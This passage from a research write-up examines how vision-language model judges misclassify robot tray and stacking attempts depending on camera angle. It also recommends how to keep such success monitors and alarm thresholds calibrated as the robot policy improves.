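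Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 32 tray hovers in the main test set from the low front camera, so Guan and colleagues recorded no blind spot there. But all 32 were above the rim, so the test set had no hovers at the heights needed to reveal one.

With the other cameras, Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 160 below-rim hovers from above, 16 from the side and all 160 from the oblique view. A second camera can therefore help a great deal or not at all, depending on its angle.

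In related experiments, the judge itself chose which attempts to train on. When Qwen3-VL-8B chose them for the tray task using the low front camera, the final success rate was 75.6%. Requiring a second view to confirm each acceptance raised it to 94.0%. A stricter cut-off was riskier. In a stacking task, it discarded about two thirds of the successes in the test scenes and lowered the final success rate from 91.4% to 72.8%.

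The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In a later run of the same tray set-up, Guan and colleagues shuffled the judge's errors among the attempts in each round without changing how many successes and failures it accepted. The final success rate was 92.8% with shuffled errors and 75.8% with the judge's original errors. The effect varied across the eight set-ups, and without shuffling, the targeted failures clearly increased in only four.

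### Keeping the monitor up to date

A laboratory should regularly label a new set of the current policy's failures, because the error rates from the initial validation were measured on an older mix of failures. This gets harder as the policy improves and failures become rarer. A random sample of 100 attempts from the trained tray policy would contain about two hovers, and collecting 30 hovers would take about 1,700 attempts. Attempts where the verdicts from two cameras differ are a good place to look for more failures.

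Staged test cases can fill the gap if they are close to the line between success and failure. For the tray, these would include cubes held at several heights above and below the rim, and cubes that have only just come to rest. The staged cases show how often the judge errs at each height, and the random sample shows how often each height occurs. Where the judge fails, another sensor may show whether the task succeeded. For example, a gripper that measures whether it is holding something can detect a hovering cube without an image.

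Reports should give the number of missed failures per attempt, which shows how often an error gets through, and the share of failures missed, which shows how much protection the monitor provides when something does go wrong. They should also give the counts behind both figures. After training, the tray policy has far fewer missed failures per attempt, but the monitor misses a larger share of the failures that still occur.

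The alarm setting needs the same regular review. In RESCUE's formula, alarms bring less benefit when the policy fails less often. If the policy there improved from 13.7% failures to 3%, with the other quantities unchanged, even a detector that caught every failure would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on less than about 0.6% of successful attempts, down from 2.9%. An alarm threshold that helped with the old policy could therefore do more harm than good with the new one.
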